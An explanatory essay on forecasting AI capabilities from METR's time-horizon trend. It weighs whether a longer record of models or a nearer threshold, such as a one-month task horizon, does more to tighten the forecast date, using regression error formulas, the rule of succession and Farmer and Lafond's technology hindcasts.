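# Updating on an AI capabilities trend: what more data points add and what a nearer threshold adds

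## A capability curve, a threshold and two kinds of progress

Trend extrapolation is one of the main ways of forecasting progress in artificial intelligence. A forecaster measures how capable AI models were at successive dates, fits a curve to the measurements, and extends it to a chosen threshold, such as the point where AI could do all of a company's programming. Each new model is a reason to revise the forecast. How much to revise it is not obvious, because as time passes the forecaster gets more data points and the threshold also gets nearer.

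The best-known curve of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its researchers wanted one scale for both the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of 2025. Almost no ordinary test can cover that range, because either the old models score near zero or the new ones score near full marks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed grading tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length, on this measure, at which the model has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50%.

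### From test results to one point

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the hardest takes about eight hours and involves writing custom graphics-chip code to make a financial backtesting tool run much faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks while being timed, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. Where they had no usable human time, they estimated one.

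Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so the researchers fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the ratio t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a model with a one-hour 50% horizon has roughly a 65% chance on a half-hour task, 35% on a two-hour task and 12% on a ten-hour task.

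The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long a model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Models can also complete some tasks longer than their horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and still completed several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the horizon in passing as the longest task a model can manage, which is incorrect, before giving the correct definition. The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

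A single such point is fairly imprecise. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often leaves a model's time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

### From points to a date

The next step is to plot each horizon against the model's release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, so on an ordinary scale the early models would all lie along the bottom of the chart. Kwa and colleagues therefore took logarithms of the horizons and found that the points fell close to a straight line. A straight line through logarithms means exponential growth, and its slope gives the time the horizon takes to double. They estimated this doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

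With a doubling time in hand, anyone can do the basic extrapolation on paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of the original estimates. Suppose the level of interest is one month of human work, which at normal working hours is 167 hours. Seven doublings of one hour give 128 hours and eight give 256, so the answer lies in between, at about 7.4. At seven months each, 7.4 doublings take about 52 months, which leads from February 2025 to the middle of 2029. Kwa and colleagues, using all their data, also arrived at a central estimate of mid-2029. In general:

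time to go = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The estimate is more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the starting horizon. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from the low end adds about six months to the 52-month estimate, and starting from the high end subtracts about six. An error in the doubling time applies to every one of the 7.4 doublings. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, which would shorten the estimate to about 32 and 22 months. Kwa and colleagues show with an earlier model, OpenAI's o1, that doubling the doubling time would delay the one-month horizon by 4.8 years, while halving the starting horizon would delay it by 0.6 years.

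The growth rate of the time horizons seems to be better known than their levels. Tasks that are unusually easy for AI raise every model's horizon together, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope much. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the treatment of the human times in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This is reassuring about the timing of the tasks, but it doesn't settle which years to include in the fit, a choice that matters much more, as the doubling times of 131 and 89 days show.

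The *threshold* is the level on the curve whose crossing date the forecaster wants to know. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours partly because a new employee takes around a month to learn the job and start producing value, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up context as an employee does. Other thresholds describe an event in the world. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. To place that on METR's curve, a forecaster also has to guess which horizon it corresponds to. Forecasters who use different thresholds can seem to disagree when they don't, as the blogger thezvi warned in *Quickly, There’s No Time* in November 2026.

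The *record* is the set of observations so far. Its size can be measured by the number of observations or by the time they cover. Five models released in one month add five observations but almost no time. The record in Kwa and colleagues' study was 12 frontier models over six years. The *remaining distance* is how far the curve still has to go to reach the threshold, counted in doublings or in time. Doublings are a convenient unit, but they are not all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

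The *curve model* is the mathematical form that the forecaster fits to the record and extends past it. METR uses an exponential. One alternative is superexponential growth, in which the doubling time gets shorter. Another is a logistic curve over time, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. METR also fits a logistic curve to each model's results, but for a different purpose.

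### A level on a date, and the date of a level

A forecast should come with a *prediction interval*, a range expected to contain the future value with a stated probability, say 80%. It should cover more than a confidence interval for the doubling time, which reflects only uncertainty about the slope of the line. Kwa and colleagues give an 80% interval about two years wide for the arrival of the one-month horizon, beginning in mid-2028. They print the upper end as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another. The interval leaves out future changes in the trend and whether results on their tasks carry over to real work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty. It is better read as the spread of dates that noise in the data would produce if the trend continued.

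A forecast interval can also cover either the height of the curve on a given date or the date when it reaches a given height. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an interval of the first kind. It forecasts a best 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. The gap between 15 and 40 hours is about 1.4 doublings, which would take about ten months if horizons double every seven months and less than six if they double every four. The same uncertainty about the level therefore means less uncertainty about the date when the curve is climbing faster.

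The two forms also differ in shape. In the worked example, growth of one doubling every seven months is about 1.7 doublings a year. Suppose the true rate could be half a doubling a year higher or lower. After 52 months, the level would be off by about 2.2 doublings in either direction. The error in the date is lopsided, because faster growth brings the one-month horizon forward by about 12 months, while slower growth pushes it back by about 21. If growth stops short of the threshold, the level can still be forecast, but the date never comes. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about next year's level and still have very little idea of the latest date by which a distant threshold will be crossed.

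### One year later

If the seven-month doubling trend holds exactly, the one-hour horizon of February 2025 becomes 3.3 hours by February 2026. The remaining distance falls from 7.4 doublings to 5.7, or from 52 months to 40. Over the same year, the record grows from six years to seven. The forecaster now has a longer record and a nearer threshold. How much of any gain in confidence should come from each?

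More data and a nearer threshold can come separately. Kwa and colleagues at first had nine models from 2023 and 2024, which gave very wide error bars, so they wrote a set of very short tasks that let them measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as well. This extended the record back to 2019 but brought the threshold no closer. A forecaster can also keep the data fixed and pick a lower threshold, such as a 40-hour working week instead of the 167-hour month. That cuts the distance from 7.4 doublings to 5.3 without adding any information about AI. The two changes are easily confused because both happen as each calendar year passes.

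Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR's estimate of its horizon, after a correction to the statistical model in March, was about 12 hours, already half the essay's forecast for the end of December. From 12 hours, the one-month threshold is 3.8 doublings away. A forecaster who kept the seven-month doubling time would have moved the crossing from mid-2029 to spring 2028, purely because the starting point was higher. One who also switched to the 131-day figure would have moved it to the middle of 2027. The first revision uses the new point only to update the current horizon, while the second also uses the recent points as evidence of how fast the horizon is growing. An argument about "updating on the new model" can easily confuse the two.

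METR has also changed its test. It marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the task suite it was using in early 2026. For its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added tasks that should take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Points from a new suite may not be strictly comparable with the old ones.

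To see what each change can do, it helps to ask how the forecast might fail.

The forecaster may have misestimated the trend's growth rate. More data reduce this error, particularly if they span a longer time. A nearer threshold reduces the error's effect on the forecast, because the error builds up over fewer doublings.

New shocks, such as a better training method or a shortage of computing power, can also push the curve off its path after the forecast is made. A longer record can show how large such shocks tend to be but cannot prevent the next one, whereas a nearer threshold leaves less time for them to occur.

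Finally, the curve model may be wrong. More data points help with this problem only if they fall where the rival curves differ. A nearer threshold usually helps because the curves have less room to diverge before reaching it, but it doesn't help if the trend is about to bend.

Forecasters weigh these errors differently. Some rely mostly on the growing number of data points. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, for instance, described the faster trend since 2024 as speculative when it rested on six points and as confirmed after METR's January 2026 revision. Others think the shorter distance to the threshold improves forecasts more, and a third group doubts that either helps much while the shape of the curve ahead is unknown. A more precise forecast may also be less useful if it arrives when little time is left to act on it.

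## The case that a longer record makes the curve more reliable

The most direct argument for a longer record is that it gives a more precise estimate of the growth rate, which is needed to extend the trend. How much more precise depends on the kind of noise that pushes the points off the line, and the two usual assumptions about noise give very different answers.

### What twenty releases in a year are worth

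Suppose that each model's error is its own. One model lands above the line because it got lucky on a few tasks, and this makes the next model no more likely to land above it. The standard error of the slope, meaning the typical size of the mistake in the estimated growth rate, is then about

σ√12 / (S√n)

for n evenly spaced points over a span of S years. Here σ is the typical distance of a point from the line, in doublings. The √12 comes from the spacing, since dates spread evenly over S years have a standard deviation of S/√12. Span counts for more than number in this formula. Twice as many points over the same span divide the error by 1.4, while the same number of points over twice the span divide it by 2.

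In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues report that a straight line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. With growth of 1.76 doublings a year over six years, this means a typical point is off the line by at most about 0.6 doublings, or a factor of 1.5. Twelve models over six years then give a standard error of 0.10 doublings a year, and a 95% range for the doubling time of roughly 186 to 233 days. The published range of 166 to 240 days is similar, although the researchers got it by redrawing the tasks and attempts at random 10,000 times.

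The formula also measures how much precision METR gained by extending its record back to GPT-2. Nine models over two years give a standard error of about 0.35 doublings a year. Three more models from the same two years would have reduced it to 0.30, but three models from 2019 to 2022 reduce it to 0.10. In practice, too, the estimate from the short record depended heavily on which models were included. The estimated doubling time was about six months using models from 2023 to early 2025, and about three months using only those from 2024.

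Twenty releases in a year is plausible, since METR's log of updates lists about eighteen models added between June 2025 and May 2026, though not all of them were the most capable of their time. If errors are independent, adding a year with two models to the six-year record lowers the standard error of the growth rate from 0.10 to 0.08, while adding a year with twenty models halves it to 0.05. (The twenty are bunched in the final year, which breaks the assumption of even spacing, but an exact calculation also gives 0.05.)

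This changes completely if shocks accumulate. A new training method that lifts one model stays available for the models after it, so the curve carries on from the higher level and doesn't drop back to the old line. Such a series is a random walk with drift, which Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found to forecast technology costs better on average than a line with independent errors. The natural estimate of the drift is the average yearly change. If y₀, y₁ and so on are the logarithms of the horizon at the end of each year, that average is

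[(y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + … + (y_S − y_{S−1})] / S = (y_S − y₀) / S

All the values between the first and the last cancel out. The error in the drift is the sum of S yearly shocks divided by S, typically σ/√S, where σ now stands for the size of one year's shock. It doesn't depend on the number of models. If a year's shock is typically 0.6 doublings, the typical error is 0.24 doublings a year for a six-year record and 0.23 for a seven-year record, whether the seventh year adds two models or twenty. Halving the six-year error would take a 24-year record.

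METR's record probably contains both measurement error and shocks. Twenty releases in one year would average out some of the measurement error at the recent end of the curve and help estimate how large the shocks tend to be. But they would do little to show whether that year's growth was typical, so for estimating the long-run rate they are closer to one new observation than to twenty.

### Why imprecise horizons can still give a good slope

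Another worry is that the points themselves are so uncertain. Thomas Kwa, the original study's first author, conceded much of this in a METR note in January 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The error bars have grown beyond the usual factor of two as models approach the limits of the test. Comparisons between models are slightly more precise, but Kwa saw little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the last. The intervals soon got wider, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the one for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66.

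Kwa's defence is that the slope matters more than any single horizon, and that the horizons cover several orders of magnitude. From GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes is a factor of 3,300, or nearly 12 doublings. If the horizon at one end is wrong by a factor of two, that is an error of one doubling in 12, and a rate calculated from the two ends changes by about 8%. The models of 2023 to early 2025 covered only about five doublings, so the same mistake would have changed their rate by 20%. More generally, dividing the standard error of the slope by the slope gives a percentage error of

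σ√12 / (R√n)

where R is the number of doublings the record covers. Calendar time has dropped out. If errors are independent, a fast-growing quantity gives a good percentage estimate of its own growth rate sooner than a slow-growing one.

Kwa gives the example of GPT-2, whose horizon might be half a second or three seconds without changing the slope much. This slightly understates the effect. Using only GPT-2 and o3, the doubling time would be about 165 days with the lower figure and 203 with the higher. A fit to all twelve models would change less, because the other eleven also constrain the line. Still, a sixfold error in the most extreme point of the record shifts the doubling time by only weeks, whereas a sixfold error in the latest horizon would invalidate any statement about what that model can do.

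The same reasoning applies to errors that grow with the length of the task. The longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. Suppose the estimated human times are right for the shortest tasks but gradually drift to double the true time for the longest. Then one of the 13 doublings is false. The long-run slope was stable when METR revised its task suite in January 2026. The doubling time for the full record stayed at about 196 days, while the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

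But the protection comes from the length of the record, so it is much weaker for recent growth. In his note, Kwa relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times. If these estimates are systematically off, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The time horizon grew from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, barely more than one doubling, and an error of a factor of 1.4 in the long tasks could account for nearly half of that growth. METR's statistical correction in March 2026 was a small example of this problem. It lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling, and those of earlier models by less, which is trivial over 12 doublings but not over one.

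Kwa's argument seems right about the average rate since 2019. But a forecast depends on the future rate, which matches that average only if the trend has kept the same form and continues to do so.

### How much a successful prediction proves

A curve that keeps predicting new models correctly seems to deserve more trust, but how much more depends on what rival curves predicted. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability one curve gave to an observation, divided by the probability a rival gave to it. A forecaster multiplies their prior odds between the two curves by this ratio to get their updated odds. If both curves gave the observation the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however accurate the prediction was.

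METR's record offers a real case. Besides the 207-day doubling time for the whole record, Kwa and colleagues reported one of 143 days for the models of 2024. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025, the slower rate predicts a horizon of 3.4 hours a year later, and the faster rate predicts 5.9 hours. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The slower rate was too low by 1.8 doublings and the faster one by 1.0. METR's intervals for the two models imply a combined standard error of about one doubling, so with normally distributed errors the likelihood ratio is

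exp[(1.8² − 1.0²) / 2] ≈ 3

in favour of the faster rate. A forecaster who had thought the two equally likely should now put about 75% on the faster one.

The same measurement is much stronger evidence against linear growth. If the horizon had grown by a fixed amount each year, from two seconds in 2019 to 60 minutes in 2025, it would gain ten minutes a year and reach 70 minutes in February 2026. The measurement favors even the slower exponential over this by more than 50 to 1. But it can't distinguish the slower exponential from a logistic curve that starts at the same growth rate and levels off at 2,000 hours. Their predictions for February 2026 are within 15 seconds of each other, so the likelihood ratio between them is practically 1, and would be even if the measurement had matched both predictions perfectly.

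The precision of the measurement also matters. If the combined standard error had been half a doubling instead of a whole one, the likelihood ratio between the two exponential rates would have been about 90 instead of 3. Four measurements of the existing quality, with independent errors, would provide as much evidence. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the same reason for caution about the 12-hour figure, since METR's suite has few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for them are guesses.

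Forecasters look for points where rival curves disagree. In August 2025 tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes. A reader replied that this was strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, because that curve reached four hours by the end of the year. A seven-month doubling time would have taken the horizon from 25 minutes to only about 40 by then. Even a noisy measurement can distinguish between predictions that far apart. However, the GPT-5 result is much weaker evidence against a superexponential curve that starts more gently.

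Older models can also test a trend. GPT-4o had a horizon of about nine minutes in May 2024. Counting back from there to GPT-2 in February 2019, the six-month doubling time gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.4 seconds, and the three-month doubling time of 2024 gives it about a quarter of a millisecond. The measured value was two seconds. The six-month trend came reasonably close, and in the researchers' own comparison the trend of 2023 to 2025 agreed with the longer one within the margin of error. The three-month trend was too low by a factor of thousands. But GPT-2 only rules out a three-month doubling time that had held since 2019. It is not evidence against the view that growth sped up in 2024, because that view implies nothing about GPT-2's horizon.

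This limits the argument from survival. The record since 2019 rules out straight-line growth and is good evidence for roughly exponential growth over that period, but it doesn't favor the exponential over curves that match it so far and diverge later.

### The chance that the trend breaks

A longer record might still help with such curves in a cruder way. If the trend has run for years without a break, perhaps breaks are rare. The *rule of succession*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, gives a probability of a break based on the length of the record.

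Suppose that in each year the trend breaks with the same unknown probability p, and that before seeing any data the forecaster considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The LessWrong page *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the rule with billiard balls, and the picture works here too. Roll a ball onto a table and let its distance from the left edge, as a fraction of the table's width, be p. Then roll one more ball for each year and count a break if it stops to the left of the first. All the left-to-right orders of the balls are equally likely. For n years to pass without a break, the first ball must be the leftmost of n + 1, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). For n + k years to pass, it must be the leftmost of n + k + 1, with a probability of 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance of k more quiet years after n quiet ones:

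(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

If a trend has held for seven years and the threshold is two years away, the chance that the trend lasts until then is 8/10, or 0.80. One more year of record, with the threshold still two years away, raises the chance to 9/11, or 0.82. Reaching 0.90 this way would take a 17-year record with no break in the trend.

The usual objection is that these numbers come more from the assumptions than from the data. A uniform prior implies a 50% chance of a break in the first year, and *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* argues that the rule therefore overestimates the probability of unprecedented events. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to a report by the researcher Tom Davidson, applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The result is absurd, since the scientists who met at Dartmouth in 1956 to found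 the field of AI should have given themselves a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* adds that very small probabilities deserve more weight than a uniform prior gives them, because many processes rarely succeed.

The choice of period is arbitrary too. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years and want the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. They have the same data, but by choosing different periods they started from different priors without noticing.

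Both problems have fixes. Sevilla and Erdil treat events as arriving at an unknown rate in continuous time. If none has occurred in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T)⁻¹, which gives the same answer whether time is measured in days or decades. With a seven-year record and two years to go, that chance is 7/9, or 0.78. Davidson uses historical examples to choose the chance of the event in the first period, instead of accepting 50%. For trend breaks, a forecaster might start from 10% a year. The uniform prior also gives zero probability to a trend that never breaks. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) discusses a rule by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that allows for such a trend, and putting half the prior on "never" reproduces this rule. Half seems far too much for AI time horizons, because an AI that could do tasks of any length would have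 an infinite horizon and so break any exponential.

| Assumption | Chance of two more quiet years after seven | After eight |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, yearly periods | 0.800 | 0.818 |
| Uniform prior, monthly periods | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| Sevilla and Erdil's rule | 0.778 | 0.800 |
| 10% chance of a break in the first year | 0.889 | 0.895 |
| Half the prior on no break ever | 0.978 | 0.982 |

The objection is therefore correct about the level, which ranges from 0.78 to 0.98 depending on the prior. The length of the period hardly matters here, and one more year of record adds at most about two percentage points on any row. A forecaster who is quite unsure which prior to use can still conclude that one more quiet year, by itself, should not change the forecast much.

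A harder problem is whether to measure a trend's record in calendar years. Davidson also counted trials by growth in computing power and in research effort, and the central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. The difference could be larger for trend breaks. Suppose the chance of a break is proportional to the amount of research done, and that amount doubles every year. The last seven years then contain about twice as much research as the latest year, and the next two will contain six times as much as the latest year. Measured by research, Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives the trend only a 25% chance of lasting two more years. Another year without a break wouldn't raise that chance, because the research in the following two years would have doubled as well. Nobody knows that breaks work like this, but the assumption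 is plausible for a field growing so fast.

The forecaster also has to decide whether the record contains breaks. The faster doubling since 2024 could count as one, and there may be another. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors), the company's test scores follow a line that gets about twice as steep around October 2025. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported, so outsiders can't refit that line. The scores also measure something different from METR's time horizons, so a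 bend in the scores doesn't necessarily mean the time horizon trend has bent too.

Under Sevilla and Erdil's rule, a seven-year record with no breaks gives a 0.78 chance of two more years without one. Each break in the record multiplies that chance by another 7/9, so it falls to 0.60 with one break and 0.47 with two. Deciding whether to call the change of 2024 a break therefore changes the chance about eight times as much as adding a year to the record. Both possible breaks were accelerations, so a forecaster who kept using the long-run average would have predicted too late a date for the threshold.

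## The case that nearness to the threshold matters more

A nearer threshold reduces two kinds of forecast error, because new shocks and the error from a mistaken growth rate both have less time to build up. Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the two errors should be and checked their result against historical data for dozens of technologies.

### A test on 53 technologies

They began with yearly costs or prices for 66 products, including transistors, solar modules, polyester fibre and milk. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement and modelled the log cost of each of the other 53 as a random walk with drift. Only the drift and the typical size of the shocks differ between products. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year, for instance, and the cost of milk in the United States by about 2%.

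Farmer and Lafond then ran hindcasts, which are forecasts of past values using only earlier data. For each product and each possible starting year, they took the six latest yearly costs, averaged the five changes between them, and projected that average change up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

The size of the error to expect follows from a short derivation. Let m be the number of yearly changes in the record (so there are m + 1 observations), and let τ be the number of years ahead. If μ is the true drift, μ̂ the estimate of it, and n₁ to n_τ the shocks between the forecast and its target date, then

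error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ)

Suppose every yearly shock has variance K². The average of m changes then has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies the error in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², to give K²τ²/m. The future shocks add K²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

To compare milk with transistors, Farmer and Lafond divided each squared error by their estimate of K² from the same short record. The estimate causes a complication. A few yearly changes can be very similar by luck, which makes K look too small and the error look enormous in comparison. Allowing for this gives

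normalised squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The factor in front is 2 for five yearly changes, 1.22 for twelve and 1.07 for thirty. The τ term inside the brackets comes from future shocks and would remain even if the record were infinitely long. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated growth rate. It is small for near targets, equals the shock term when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back, and is larger beyond that.

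The real errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference in size to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one. They let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, and with θ = 0.63 the predicted errors matched the real ones at almost all of the 20 distances. They chose 0.63 to match the size of the errors, so that match doesn't test the theory. The way the errors grew with distance is better evidence, because adjusting one number is unlikely to have produced a match at so many distances if the errors had grown differently from the formula. The autocorrelation explanation is less certain than the fit, because the values of θ estimated for individual products average only 0.25.

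More data also reduced the errors. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors fell roughly as much as theory predicts if each product's drift is constant. Some of the products had trend breaks, and the errors include their effects. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead showed some sign of bias, with progress a little slower than forecast.

Farmer and Lafond also found that products that improved faster had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost halving about 1.2 times a year, while METR's time horizon has doubled about 1.7 times a year. Extending their two fitted curves to that speed gives a typical yearly shock of between 0.8 and 1.4 doublings. With a six-year record, a forecast 52 months ahead would then typically be off by 2.3 to 3.7 doublings, or 16 to 26 months at seven months per doubling. This extrapolation is speculative,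 since time horizons aren't costs and no product in the data improved so fast. But it suggests that an 80% interval two years wide, like the one in METR's original study, is too narrow even if the trend never breaks.

### One more year of data or one year less to go

Suppose the record has twelve yearly changes and the threshold is twelve years away. The formula gives (11/9) × (12 + 144/12) = 29.3. The table shows the results with four more changes, four fewer years to go, or both. The last column uses Farmer and Lafond's approximate formula for shocks that partly carry over.

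| Record and distance | Independent shocks | Shocks with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 changes, 12 years to go | 29.3 | 52.5 |
| 16 changes, 12 years to go | 24.2 | 43.7 |
| 12 changes, 8 years to go | 16.3 | 28.7 |
| 16 changes, 8 years to go | 13.8 | 24.5 |

Four more changes lower the squared error by 17%, and four fewer years lower it by 44%. The typical error, which is the square root, falls by 9% and 25% respectively. Autocorrelation makes every forecast worse but barely affects the comparison.

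Even an infinitely long record would leave a squared error of 12, all of it from future shocks. A forecaster with the original twelve changes gets the same squared error once the threshold is 6.4 years away.

More data can still win if the threshold is far enough away. To find the break-even point, it is simplest to leave out the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3), which reflects uncertainty about K and not the expected size of the error itself. One more yearly change then lowers the squared error by about τ²/m², in units of K², and one year less to go lowers it by about 1 + 2τ/m. Writing r for τ/m, the extra data help more only if

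r² > 1 + 2r, which means r > 1 + √2 ≈ 2.4

For more data to matter as much as nearness, the threshold must therefore be at least 2.4 times as far ahead as the record reaches back. (Keeping the factor lowers this to about 2 for a record of twelve changes, because more data also improve the estimate of K.) For a seven-year record, the break-even distance is about 17 years, and few forecasters trust a trend that far. *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes AI Futures Project's main forecasting model, gives the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. This implies a ratio of 1, at which nearness clearly matters more.

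The rule of succession also supports this. With a seven-year record and the threshold two years away, it gives a 0.80 chance that the trend lasts. One more year of record raises that chance to 0.82, while being one year nearer raises it to 0.89.

But the result assumes, among other things, only one observation per period, so twenty model releases in a year count no more than one. Measuring in months instead of years doesn't change this, because the length of the record and the distance to the threshold both grow twelvefold and their ratio stays the same.

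The assumption that shocks accumulate matters much more. If each model's deviation from the trend is instead independent, another year of data can reduce uncertainty more than a threshold that is a year closer, especially if that year has many releases. With 12 models over six years, each typically 0.6 doublings off the line, and a threshold 52 months past the end of the record, the height of the fitted line at the threshold has a standard error of about 0.75 doublings. Bringing the threshold a year closer lowers this to 0.66. Another year of data lowers it to 0.64 if it includes two models and to 0.34 if it includes twenty.

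The two camps disagree partly about whether a lucky jump in the trend lasts. The assumption that such shocks last fits data on technology costs better, and it seems likely to hold for AI too. But more releases help with the part of METR's error that is specific to individual models.

There is also a sense in which nearness makes a forecast worse. Dividing the typical error by the distance gives an error proportional to

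√(1/τ + 1/m)

As the threshold gets nearer, 1/τ grows, and so does the error per year of remaining distance. With twelve changes, that error is 0.41K at twelve years and 0.46K at eight. A forecaster who can date a threshold twelve years away to within three years (25% of the time left) can date one eight years away to within about 2.2 years (about 28%). Nearness therefore reduces the error in years but slightly increases it as a share of the time left. A longer record reduces both.

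Finally, the formula assumes that the drift stays constant, so that the straight line on a logarithmic scale is the right curve model.

### From growth rates to dates

Most disputes about AI forecasts are about dates, and the effect of nearness on these is easy to calculate. If two forecasters agree on the current horizon and on the threshold, then

gap between their dates = doublings left × difference in their doubling times

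Suppose one forecaster expects a doubling time of seven months and another expects METR's faster figure of 131 days, or 4.3 months. A one-month threshold is 7.4 doublings away from a one-hour horizon, so their predicted dates for reaching it are 20 months apart. The threshold is only 3.8 doublings away from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, so the gap shrinks to about 10 months. This happens even if the new data don't change either forecaster's estimate of the growth rate.

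An error in the starting point doesn't shrink like this. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The one-month threshold is 5.0 doublings from the bottom of that interval and 1.3 from the top. With a doubling time of 131 days, it would take 21 months to reach from the bottom and 6 from the top. Uncertainty about where the curve is now therefore moves the date more than the dispute about how fast it is rising does.

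Someone forecasting a threshold a few doublings away would gain more from a precise measurement of the best current model than from another estimate of the long-run trend. The doubling time matters most when the threshold is distant. Farmer and Lafond's result therefore needs qualifying for near thresholds, because their formula treats the current level as known exactly.

### Which threshold is near?

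So far the threshold has been one month of human work, but nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to automate coding. From a 12-hour time horizon, one month is 3.8 doublings away and 125 work-years is about 14.3. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach the lower threshold in 27 months and the higher one in a little over eight years. At 131 days per doubling, it would reach them in 16 months and about five years. The choice of doubling time therefore moves the date by 10 months for the lower threshold and by more than three years for the higher one.

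Both thresholds are within the range that serious forecasters have considered. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario, put the horizon required for automating coding at 10 years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. The ends of that range are 13.8 doublings apart, which would take more than five years even at the forecast's own fast doubling time of 4.5 months. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, was still asking whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

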